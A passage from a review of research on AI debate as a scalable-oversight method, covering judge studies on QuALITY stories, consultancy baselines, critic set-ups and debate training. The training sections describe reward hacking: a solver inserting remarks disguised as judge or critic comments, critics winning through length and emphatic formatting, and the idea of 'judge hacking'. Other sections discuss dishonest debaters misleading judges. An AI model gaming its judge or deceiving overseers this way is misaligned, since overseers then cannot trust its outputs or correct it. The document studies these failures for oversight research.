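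For example, if a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent steps and the estimator can only assign each a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent. The estimator can thus cast doubt on a false conclusion without finding the error. But the same arithmetic would cast doubt on a true conclusion that depended on 1,000 steps. The result therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps do not change the answer much. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

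That is progress against liars, since the honest side no longer has to solve an impossible search. But it puts true answers supported only by fragile arguments at a disadvantage, and nobody knows how many important questions have such answers. Neither theorem shows that people judge the individual steps correctly. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) still cites obfuscated arguments as a limitation of debate, and studies protocols that use a single AI system instead of two opponents.

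### Reading comprehension with one round of arguments

Researchers at New York University and Stony Brook University made the kind of statistical comparison with baselines that the physics team had given up on, using a different task and much simpler debates. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, the test on long stories that the sandwiching experiment also used. The researchers reduced each question to the right answer and one tempting wrong answer.

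The researchers hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for one answer or the other. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and was supported by one to three short quotations from the story. When a judge in a preliminary round chose the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, which gave writers good reason to make their misleading arguments persuasive. In the main experiment, 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All of them could look at the story throughout. Some had nothing else, some also had the quotations, and some had both the quotations and the arguments.

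The published accuracy figures are split by how the team chose the wrong answer. About half of the questions met both criteria.

| Percent correct | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer often fooled readers in a hurry | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Wrong answer seemed the best decoy to people who had read the story | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |
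| Both | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |

Judges with arguments beat judges who had only the story in every row, by 1.0 to 5.2 points. Judges who saw the quotations without the arguments scored another 1.6 to 4.6 points higher, so the help came from the evidence, and the arguments added nothing to it. Without this second comparison, debate could have appeared to work. Parrish and colleagues concluded that they had no clear sign of any effect from the arguments.

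The team considered several explanations for the null result. The time limit seems not to have been the main one, since pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and most workers in the main study answered before their time ran out. Distrust may have played a part. Of the 91 workers who completed a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after being misled, but these 21 were no more or less accurate than the rest. The explanation that led to a second study was that each writer argued for one answer and nobody pointed out what was wrong with the other side's case. The team said that the study was not strong evidence against debate in general, and that debate might take several turns to help.

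### A second round, with more time

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested that suggestion a few months later. New writers wrote replies to the existing arguments. To find better judges, the team hired 32 freelancers for a trial and kept the 16 who answered most accurately. These judges had five minutes for each judgment. They gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the replies, and could abstain.

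All judges had the story and the quotations, so the comparison isolated the effect of the arguments. The team also varied the bonuses. In one version it paid to abstain when less than 60 percent sure, and in the other when less than 75 percent sure. These are the verdicts from the second stage, with accuracy among the answered questions worked out from the published figures:

| Percent | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct, of those answered |
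|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent rule, no arguments | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 81.0 |
| 60 percent rule, arguments and replies | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 77.7 |
| 75 percent rule, no arguments | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 83.0 |
| 75 percent rule, arguments and replies | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 82.9 |

The arguments seem to have done slight harm under the looser rule and none under the stricter one, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only 16 judges, the study could easily have missed an effect of a few points in either direction, though a large benefit is hard to reconcile with the figures.

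Poor writing does not explain the result. Members of the team rated a sample of the arguments and replies, and each type averaged above 7 out of 10. About 90 percent of the replies defending right answers, and 85 percent of those defending wrong ones, clearly addressed the opposing argument. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the choice of questions was responsible. Some questions had one answer that the text plainly supported, which put the person arguing for the wrong answer at a strong disadvantage. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and a reasonable person could defend either answer. Debate may not help much when the answer marked wrong is only somewhat worse than the one marked right.

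### What short written arguments can show

Both studies tested whether a fixed set of short arguments helps someone who already has the text and some well-chosen quotations. They are good evidence that such arguments do not help much, at least with stories. This matters to anyone who plans to show users arguments for and against an AI system's answer and expects them to work out whether it is correct.

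These studies are weaker evidence about the game proposed in 2018, in which each debater answers the other until they reach one point that the judge can settle. In the studies, the exchange stopped after at most one reply. The judge could not ask questions, and the person who wrote a reply had not necessarily written the opening case. The writers got bonuses and feedback but had little chance to become expert players. Irving and Askell had asked for tasks in which the debaters know more than the judge. The writers did know the stories better, but a judge with the story open for five minutes could do some of the checking alone, which left less for a debate to add. The second study had also selected its judges for being good at this kind of checking.

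The abstract of the second study slightly overstates its negative result when it suggests that, for reading-comprehension questions, "debate is not a helpful format". The experiment tested only two written turns with the story available, and the paper's conclusion says debate may still help elsewhere, for instance on highly technical tasks.

The brevity of the debates does not explain every failure. The physics debates at OpenAI were interactive, with capable judges who took up to an hour, and the early versions still failed. More turns may not help either. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared one-turn and two-turn debates between trained models and found judges equally accurate on both. Hiding the story from the judge did change the results on QuALITY. In several later studies that did this, debate beat its baselines.

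## Judge studies since 2023: when debate beats its baselines

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first experiment in which debate significantly helped human judges. As in the two-turn study, judges chose between a right answer and one tempting wrong answer to questions about QuALITY stories. But this time the judges couldn't read the story, the debaters were experienced, and the judge decided when to stop the debate.

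### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, including twelve undergraduates on New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. The debaters had the whole story, about 27,700 characters on average, while the judge saw only the question, the two answers and what the debaters wrote. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. In the consultancy sessions, a single consultant had twice as much space and argued for the right answer half the time.

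After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability for the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who stopped at once with even odds scored −1. After two extra rounds, a judge who put 90 percent on the right answer scored about −0.25, and one who put 90 percent on the wrong answer scored about −3.4. Judges therefore did best by reporting what they believed, and confident mistakes lowered their scores sharply.

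The team ran 413 sessions, some with people arguing and some with OpenAI's model GPT-4. People judged all of them.

| Percent of verdicts correct | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People arguing | 84 | 74 |
| GPT-4 arguing | 78 | 80 |

The ten-point gain with human debaters was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The team did not test judges without help, but such judges would have scored about 50 percent. In 91 percent of debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45 and 55 percent.

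Debate helped judges mainly because an opponent could bring out evidence. In 52 percent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key passage out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opposing debater could quote it. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for human consultancy. Under the scoring rule, human debate was the only one of the four set-ups in which judges scored better on average than they would have by stopping immediately at even odds.

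The paper's abstract also reports evidence that debate improves as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy gets worse. That evidence comes from comparing GPT-4 with the human debaters, but neither of GPT-4's scores differed significantly from either human score. GPT-4 was also a poor liar. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, and only 74 percent when it argued for the right one. The trend is plausible, since better liars should mislead judges more when nobody contradicts them, but this experiment cannot establish it.

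The comparison between debate and consultancy was not perfectly controlled either. The team started collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the group of participants changed in between. They also note that their dishonest debaters may have missed the best strategies for misleading a judge.

### Persuasive models as debaters

Three months later, language models did well as debaters too. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid QuALITY stories from the judge, but worked harder to make the arguments persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each turn, and another copy of the model picked the one a judge was most likely to favor. Each debate had three rounds and a total limit of 900 words.

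GPT-4-Turbo also served as a judge, so its only disadvantage relative to the debaters was that it couldn't read the story. The team chose 21 human judges from 30 candidates, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. The team didn't select for accuracy because real overseers would have no answer key.

| Percent correct | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48 | 60 |
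| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| With the whole story | 92.5 | 89 (published estimate) |

With debate, human judges were nearly as accurate as readers who had the text. But the 89 percent accuracy for those readers comes from an earlier study with a wider set of questions, and Khan and colleagues expected readers to do better on the questions in their own study. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. Extra rounds of debate did not help model judges, and weaker models became less accurate.

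The title refers to a comparison among debaters of different strengths. The team ranked 20 versions by Elo rating, a chess system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This matters because training would reward debaters for persuading the judge.

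This was a mild test of persuasion, however, because picking the best of 16 drafts puts much less pressure on a model than training it for thousands of rounds to beat a judge. The models had also learned beforehand to be honest assistants, and often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. The team reduced this problem by choosing wrong answers that were fairly plausible given the story, but they say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. They describe the result as "weak evidence" that debaters playing optimally would give the judge truthful information.

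### Why hiding the story favors debate

A judge who has not read a story can only guess why a character left her ship. If a debater quotes the line in which the character explains her reasons, the judge can answer without having to spot a subtle flaw in anyone's reasoning. Debate can therefore do much better than unaided guessing just by showing the judge the right passage.

Khan and colleagues gave the model judge only quotations, only arguments, or both to test how much the quotations mattered. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to quotations lowered accuracy because writing in its own words gave the dishonest side more ways to persuade. Quotations also helped in the 2022 study of one-turn debates, where arguments added nothing. Khan and colleagues kept arguments in their main experiment because human readers find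 them more natural.

The quotations also had to be genuine. Khan and colleagues explain that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. When human judges made mistakes in debates, it was most often because the debater defending the right answer made a weak case, usually with badly chosen quotations.

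Debate also beat consultancy, and delivering text to the judge does not explain that result, since consultants could quote the story too. In Michael and colleagues' human sessions, consultants quoted more per round than debaters did, and revealed an average of 5.8 percent of the story, compared with 3.5 percent for debaters. Debate did better with less text because an opponent could quote whatever the liar left out. This benefit of having two sides is close to what the 2018 proposal predicted, but its measured size depends on how often the consultant in the baseline lies.

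### A baseline that lies half the time

In both studies, the experimenters made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that this "forced false advocacy" can make consultancy artificially weak. Their sources for open consultancy include a post by Fabien Roger subtitled "Letting untrusted AIs choose what answer to argue for", from March 2024, a month after the paper by Khan and colleagues appeared.

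A rough calculation from the 2023 experiment shows how much this choice could matter. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40 percent of the time, so judges were right 60 percent of the time with them. If half the consultants were honest, the overall score of 74 percent means judges were right about 88 percent of the time with honest ones. If consultants could instead choose their answer and chose correctly 86 percent of the time, judges would score 0.86 × 88 + 0.14 × 60, or about 84 percent, the same as with debate.

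Consultants who had read the story could probably have managed that, since readers with no time limit answered 89 percent of these questions correctly in the earlier study. The calculation assumes that someone who sincerely believes a wrong answer is as convincing as someone assigned to defend it, which may be false. Even so, debate's ten-point lead might have disappeared against a consultant who was trying to give the right answer.

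Assigned consultancy still makes sense as a stand-in for the worst case of RLHF, because it would be a mistake to assume good faith in the baseline for a system that might deceive its overseers.

Kenton and colleagues let models choose which answer to argue for. In open consultancy, consultants convinced judges as easily when they had chosen the wrong answer as when they had chosen the right one. Training on such verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. In open debate, one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. Judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices than in open consultancy, but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

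Which method gives better overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 95 percent of the time, a small drop in accuracy on those answers can outweigh a large gain on the other 5 percent. For training, though, catching a wrong answer may be worth rejecting several good ones, since approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the error.

### How the 2024 result was received

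Khan and colleagues' paper won a best-paper award in 2024 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The abstract describes the results as "encouraging empirical evidence" that debate could help align models when nobody has the right answers to check against. That is broader than what the team tested. They did not train any model through debate, and their main experiments used only stories that the judge could not read. They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they describe their evidence as coming from "one domain" and list the hidden text, the honest models and the verified quotes as limitations.

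Kenton and colleagues called the 2024 paper's work on hidden stories promising, but said that hiding the story from the judge was an artificial restriction that made it hard to evaluate the theory's predictions. They also pointed to a few of the paper's results on tasks without hidden information, which its abstract does not mention. In those tests, the judge was the same model as the debaters, and debate did no better than direct question answering.

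Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), reviewing earlier work in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, write that recent studies overcame the null results of 2022 by making debaters more persuasive. But the later studies also hid the story from judges, and Michael and colleagues got their gain from human debaters without any such optimization. Nobody has shown that more persuasive debaters would have changed the 2022 results if judges could still read the story. Jiang and colleagues do say in their introduction that most positive findings come from experiments that withhold material from the judge.

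### When the judge has all the information

Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether debate keeps its advantage when no text is hidden from the judge. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets and made about 5 million model calls. Three sets had a text that only the debaters could read. The other six, which covered mathematics, programming, logic, science and questions with images, gave debaters and judges the same information. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

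Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task. On tasks where a text was hidden from the judge, debate also led to better judgments than having the judge answer directly without the text, but not better than letting the judge read it. On the other tasks, weaker judges did only slightly better with debate than when answering directly, or no better. Those tasks are closer to the situation that worries researchers, in which a person can see everything the AI sees but cannot follow all of its reasoning.

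Lengthening the debates, selecting better arguments and giving the judge examples made little difference to the accuracy of verdicts. Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but the effect was smaller than in earlier studies. Kenton and colleagues took this as some evidence that debate could improve as AI systems do.

They remained optimistic for two further reasons. They had tested debate only as a way to reach a verdict, not as a way to train models, which a later section covers. They also suspected that the judges were at a disadvantage because developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly, so judging a debate is less familiar. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the measured effect is still small. If model judges need special training to benefit from debate, researchers still need to show that such training helps.

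### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues reported larger gains in May 2026, without hiding anything from the judge. In their version of debate, a proposer model solves a problem and defends its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then reads everything and labels the solution right or wrong. Neither side has to defend an answer it rejects. The baseline is open consultancy, which has the proposer's defense but no critic, so the consultant is never forced to lie.

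They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. A program or an answer key could check every solution. The team measured the judges' performance by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from getting a good score by approving everything. For either class of solution, right or wrong, the F1 score is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

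TP is the number of solutions the judge correctly puts in the class, FP the number it wrongly puts there, and FN the number it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right and the judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 70 percent, but its F1 is 0.82 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

Debate helped in three pairings of debater and judge and had no significant effect in the other two. The last two columns of the table show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves, according to the team's review of the transcripts.

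| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1, points | Checked, consultancy (%) | Checked, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

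Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps only if two conditions hold. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge has to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the pairing of the two smallest Qwen models it was only 0.7 points better. The judges in both pairings checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarize what each side had said.

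All five debaters, including the two whose debates did not help, found it easier to check solutions than to produce them, so this does not explain why debate helped in some cases and not in others.

Debate helped mostly by getting judges to reject more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate, and they wrongly rejected about as many right ones as before. On the programming tasks, adding another independent consultant did not close the gap with debate, so the benefit did not come only from more computing power.

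Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. On the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. The critic's opening contained the useful information, such as an input on which a program would fail. Further argument rarely changed the verdict of a judge that had checked this claim, and it did not lead a judge that had ignored the claim to check it. For this purpose, one independent critique worked as well as a debate and used less compute.

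That weakens the result as evidence for the 2018 proposal, which relies on each side answering the other until the dispute is small enough to judge. The judges' scores were also within three points of the critics' own scores, so the judges mostly learned what a stronger model thought. Knowing that is useful if the critic is trying to be right. The experiment did not train critics to win, so nothing rewarded them for fooling the judge.

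The two conditions are also less certain than the gains. Both held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment did not test what happens when only one holds. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and that they could not fully separate the critic's advantage from other differences in ability.

### Judges with opinions

People often have opinions about the questions they want answered, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 with judges who already held opposing beliefs. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after AI debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after consultancy. Accuracy was ten points higher after debate than after consultancy, but almost two points of that gap existed before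 the sessions began.

Carro, Mester and colleagues published a larger study of prior beliefs, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in October 2026. They wrote pairs of true and false statements on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and the judge chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. The judges knew less about the subject than the debaters, but no text was withheld from them.

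The study collected 507 human judgments across five set-ups, including consultancy and group discussions. In the basic debate set-up, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a significant improvement (p = 0.028). In consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Debate therefore helped people correct their beliefs, though they were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time.

The evidence that people improved after debate is stronger than the evidence that debate works better than consultancy, in which they hear from one adviser. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The published percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

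Carro and colleagues also tested model judges. These are results for judges without any instruction about what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | < 0.01 |

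GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse, but the drop was not statistically significant. Consultancy lowered Claude's score slightly more, from 84.4 to 76.6 percent, and that drop was significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell almost 25 points, to below chance.

The paper's title is too sweeping about model judges. In another version of the experiment, where the team instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about the subject, debate significantly improved the verdicts of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison with people is also uneven. Most of the models already identified the right statement more than 84 percent of the time, while people started below 50 percent. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that this left the models little room to improve. Still, the results show that debate can make a model's verdicts worse, so researchers cannot assume that what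 works with human judges will work with model judges.

### Wider gaps and cooperative models

Oversight will matter most when the overseer is much weaker than the system, but these experiments mostly cover modest gaps. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied wider gaps in *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (2025), using four games in which one AI system tries to catch out another. They considered chains of oversight, in which each system supervises a somewhat stronger one. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four games at the same gap in Elo rating, but success became less likely in all four as the supervised system grew stronger. Debate's lead is encouraging, but the decline is a reason not to extend results from small gaps to very large ones.

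Jiang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICML in July 2026, asked whether opposition was needed. They took 620 difficult multiple-choice cases in which two strong models had independently given different answers and exactly one was right. In debates, each model had to keep defending its answer. In the alternative, disagreement resolution, the models looked for the point on which their disagreement depended and could change their answers. The judges were two much weaker models.

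| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Debate | 49.2 |
| Two consultants arguing separately | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1 |
| Stronger consultant alone, no judge | 64.6 |

The debates helped the judge only by narrowing the choice to two answers. This explains the apparent gain of almost 30 points in the judge's accuracy, since picking at random between the two models' answers would have scored 50 percent. Showing the judge two separate arguments worked better on average than debate, which beat that method in only 4 of the 12 combinations of models and questions.

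Cooperation raised accuracy because the models agreed on an answer in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge then accepted that answer almost every time. The judge therefore provided very little oversight. If both models had agreed on a false answer, whether by mistake or on purpose, the judge would nearly always have accepted it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally reliable, and warn about false agreement. The 2018 proposal made debaters opponents to guard against this danger.

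Their experiment is good evidence that debate can fail with weak judges even when one debater has the right answer. It is much weaker evidence that cooperation would be a safe replacement. Cooperation also lost its advantage with stronger judges, where debate did about 3 points better.

The table below sets out the main results by what the judge could see and what each team compared with debate.

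| Study | Judge | What the judge could see | Baseline | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Arguments and quotations, story hidden | Assigned consultancy | 84% against 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | Arguments and quotations, story hidden | Assigned consultancy | 78% against 80%, no significant difference |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Arguments and quotations, story hidden | No help; assigned consultancy | 88% against 60% and 78% |
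| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Arguments and quotations, story hidden | No help; assigned consultancy | 76% against 48% and 54% |
| Kenton and colleagues, hidden text | Models | Arguments and quotations, text hidden | Direct question answering | Better than without the text, not better than with it |
| Kenton and colleagues, other tasks | Weaker models | The same information as the debaters | Direct question answering | Small gain or none |
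| Rahman and colleagues | People with prior beliefs | Claim and arguments | Own earlier answer; assigned consultancy | Up from 63.2% to 70.1%; consultancy ended at 60.0% |
| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker models | Whole problem, solution and arguments | Open consultancy | Up 7 to 16 points of macro-F1 on three pairings, no gain on two |
| Jiang and colleagues | Weaker models | Whole question and arguments | Two separate consultants; disagreement resolution | 49.2% against 57.0% and 62.1% |
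| Carro and colleagues | People | Statements and arguments | Own earlier answer | Up from 41.3% to 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Models | Statements and arguments | Own earlier answer | Mixed: GPT-5.2 up, Claude Sonnet 4 down but not significantly |

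## Training models by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models, but most of the judge studies since 2023 used debaters that had not been trained to win. Those studies measure whether a debate helps a judge reach the right verdict. Training is a harder test because the debaters change in response to the verdicts.

Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on 95 of 100 solutions but approves any solution containing the phrase "as the official answer key confirms". An untrained model almost never writes this, so the flaw barely affects the judge's accuracy. But if the phrase turns up during training, the judge rewards it every time, and eventually every solution contains it. The unchanged judge then approves everything. Researchers call this judge hacking. Accuracy on a fixed set of transcripts is a poor predictor of it, because the flaw does harm only once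 a model has learned to exploit it.

Fixed transcripts can also make debate look less useful than it is. During training, a critic could point out that no answer key exists, and the phrase might stop earning reward before the model came to rely on it. Users of a trained model would see only its opening answer, so debate training should be judged by whether those answers improve. A judge that makes many random mistakes may still train a good model, and a more accurate judge may train a bad one if it has one habit the model can exploit.

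### The first attempts

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, described training versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 model to debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Each debater wrote one argument for its assigned answer without seeing its opponent's, because models in Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed to engage with each other. A debater's reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred its answer.

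The debaters got better at winning. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on correct answers, and its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 percent despite similar training. But both figures for the debate judge are averages across weak and strong debaters, so the 4.6-point gain came from training the judge. Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, and suspected that the models of the time were too weak to show one. The update concluded that the method "shows promise, in a simple and constrained setting".

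Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael found such a link a year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They also used hidden QuALITY stories. Their debater was a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on people's verdicts. The model debated itself and wrote two alternative speeches at each turn. The team played out the debate from each speech and adjusted the model towards the speeches that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side.

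Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31 to 67 percent, and the judge became four points more accurate. The team had not trained the judge on these debates or rewarded the debaters for being right. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate with them.

Training also changed how the models argued. The debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters that won most often with the first judge also won most often with a second judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, probably because they had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

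It is less clear how much the opponent contributed. The team compared debate with three forms of consultancy, averaging over versions of the model from different stages of training:

| What the judge saw | Judge accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One consultant with an assigned answer | 68 |
| Two opposing consultants in separate sessions, results averaged | 72 |
| Two opposing consultants side by side | 75 |
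| Debate | 77 |

Debate beat a single consultant by nine points, and seven of those came from hearing a case for both answers. Rebuttals seem to have contributed little, and one-turn and two-turn debates were equally accurate, which also suggests this. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that facing an opponent during training may account for some of the remaining two points by discouraging empty arguments.

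They call the effect "small but significant" and limit their conclusions to one kind of task and one level of ability. But they also say their results suggest that debate training is "well suited for supervising more sophisticated models". This overreads the experiment, which did not test supervision of a more sophisticated model. The judge was more capable than the debaters and lacked only access to the story.

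### Debate training at Google DeepMind

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) came closer to the original proposal. They hid no text from the judge, and the model being trained chose its own answer. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF but uses a language model instead of human raters.

The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged. On its own, the judge solved 66.7 percent of the problems set aside for testing. The larger model started slightly below that but soon exceeded it.

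In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which wrote an objection before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. For example, if six votes favored the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In these two set-ups, the team used correct answers only to measure the results. In a third, they rewarded the solver directly for being right, which gave them an approximate ceiling.

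In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert remarks written to look like comments from the judge or a critic. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge told right solutions from wrong ones with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

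MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right solutions the judge approves, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it approves, and FN the number of right ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0.

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. If it later approves 74 right solutions and 23 wrong ones, the share it approves rises from 80 to 97 percent, but the judge's MCC falls from 0.58 to 0.17. The solver's reward has gone up although its solutions are no better. The team treated a falling MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking. MCC fell steadily in the baseline but stayed level for much longer with debate, and the solver's accuracy with debate leveled off near its peak instead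 of dropping.

### What "45 percent" measures

| How the team trained the solver | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge and critic (debate) | 74.7 |
| Correct answers | 77.3 |

The paper's abstract reports the gain from debate as "45% performance gap recovered". With the unrounded scores, the calculation is:

PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

Debate therefore added about two percentage points. The formula looks like the one from the weak-to-strong experiments, but a PGR of 0 there means the student did no better than its weak supervisor, while here it means that debate did no better than a model already trained with the same judge, measured when that model performed best. If we start instead from the 66.7 percent that the judge scored by itself, which is closer to the weak-to-strong definition, debate recovers 76 percent of the gap and the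 baseline 56 percent. The 45 percent is therefore not comparable with figures from weak-to-strong experiments.

The figure is also fragile because the whole gap is less than five points. If the ceiling were one point higher, the PGR would be 37 percent, and if it were one point lower, 57 percent. The team ran the ceiling set-up only once, but ran the baseline three times and debate four times. Their analysis gives a 99.87 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the analysis treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

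Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post announcing the paper, published under the same title, explains which gap the 45 percent refers to. But neither the post nor the paper's abstract gives the two points, so a reader could easily think debate had closed nearly half of a large gap. The body of the paper more plainly describes the peak as "modestly higher" and the absolute effect as small.

### Why steady accuracy matters more than the peak

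Kenton and colleagues consider the steadiness of debate more important than its peak accuracy. To stop training the baseline at its peak of 72.6 percent, a developer needs an answer key to tell when accuracy is highest. On work nobody can check, the developer would see only the reward climbing, so a method that stays near its best accuracy as training continues is more useful than one that reaches its best briefly.

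Some of this steadiness may come from slower training. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A baseline slowed in the same way would presumably also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The solver and critic do seem to have settled, which is some evidence against this explanation. When the team matched earlier and later versions of them against each other, neither improved consistently after about 40 percent of training. A baseline trained at the slower rate would be a better check.

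The steadiness also depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate because length swayed the judge. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. The paper says that hacking the judge is "probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players.

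Even with a limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems. Its standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely conceded, because its reward was higher when the judge ruled against the solver.

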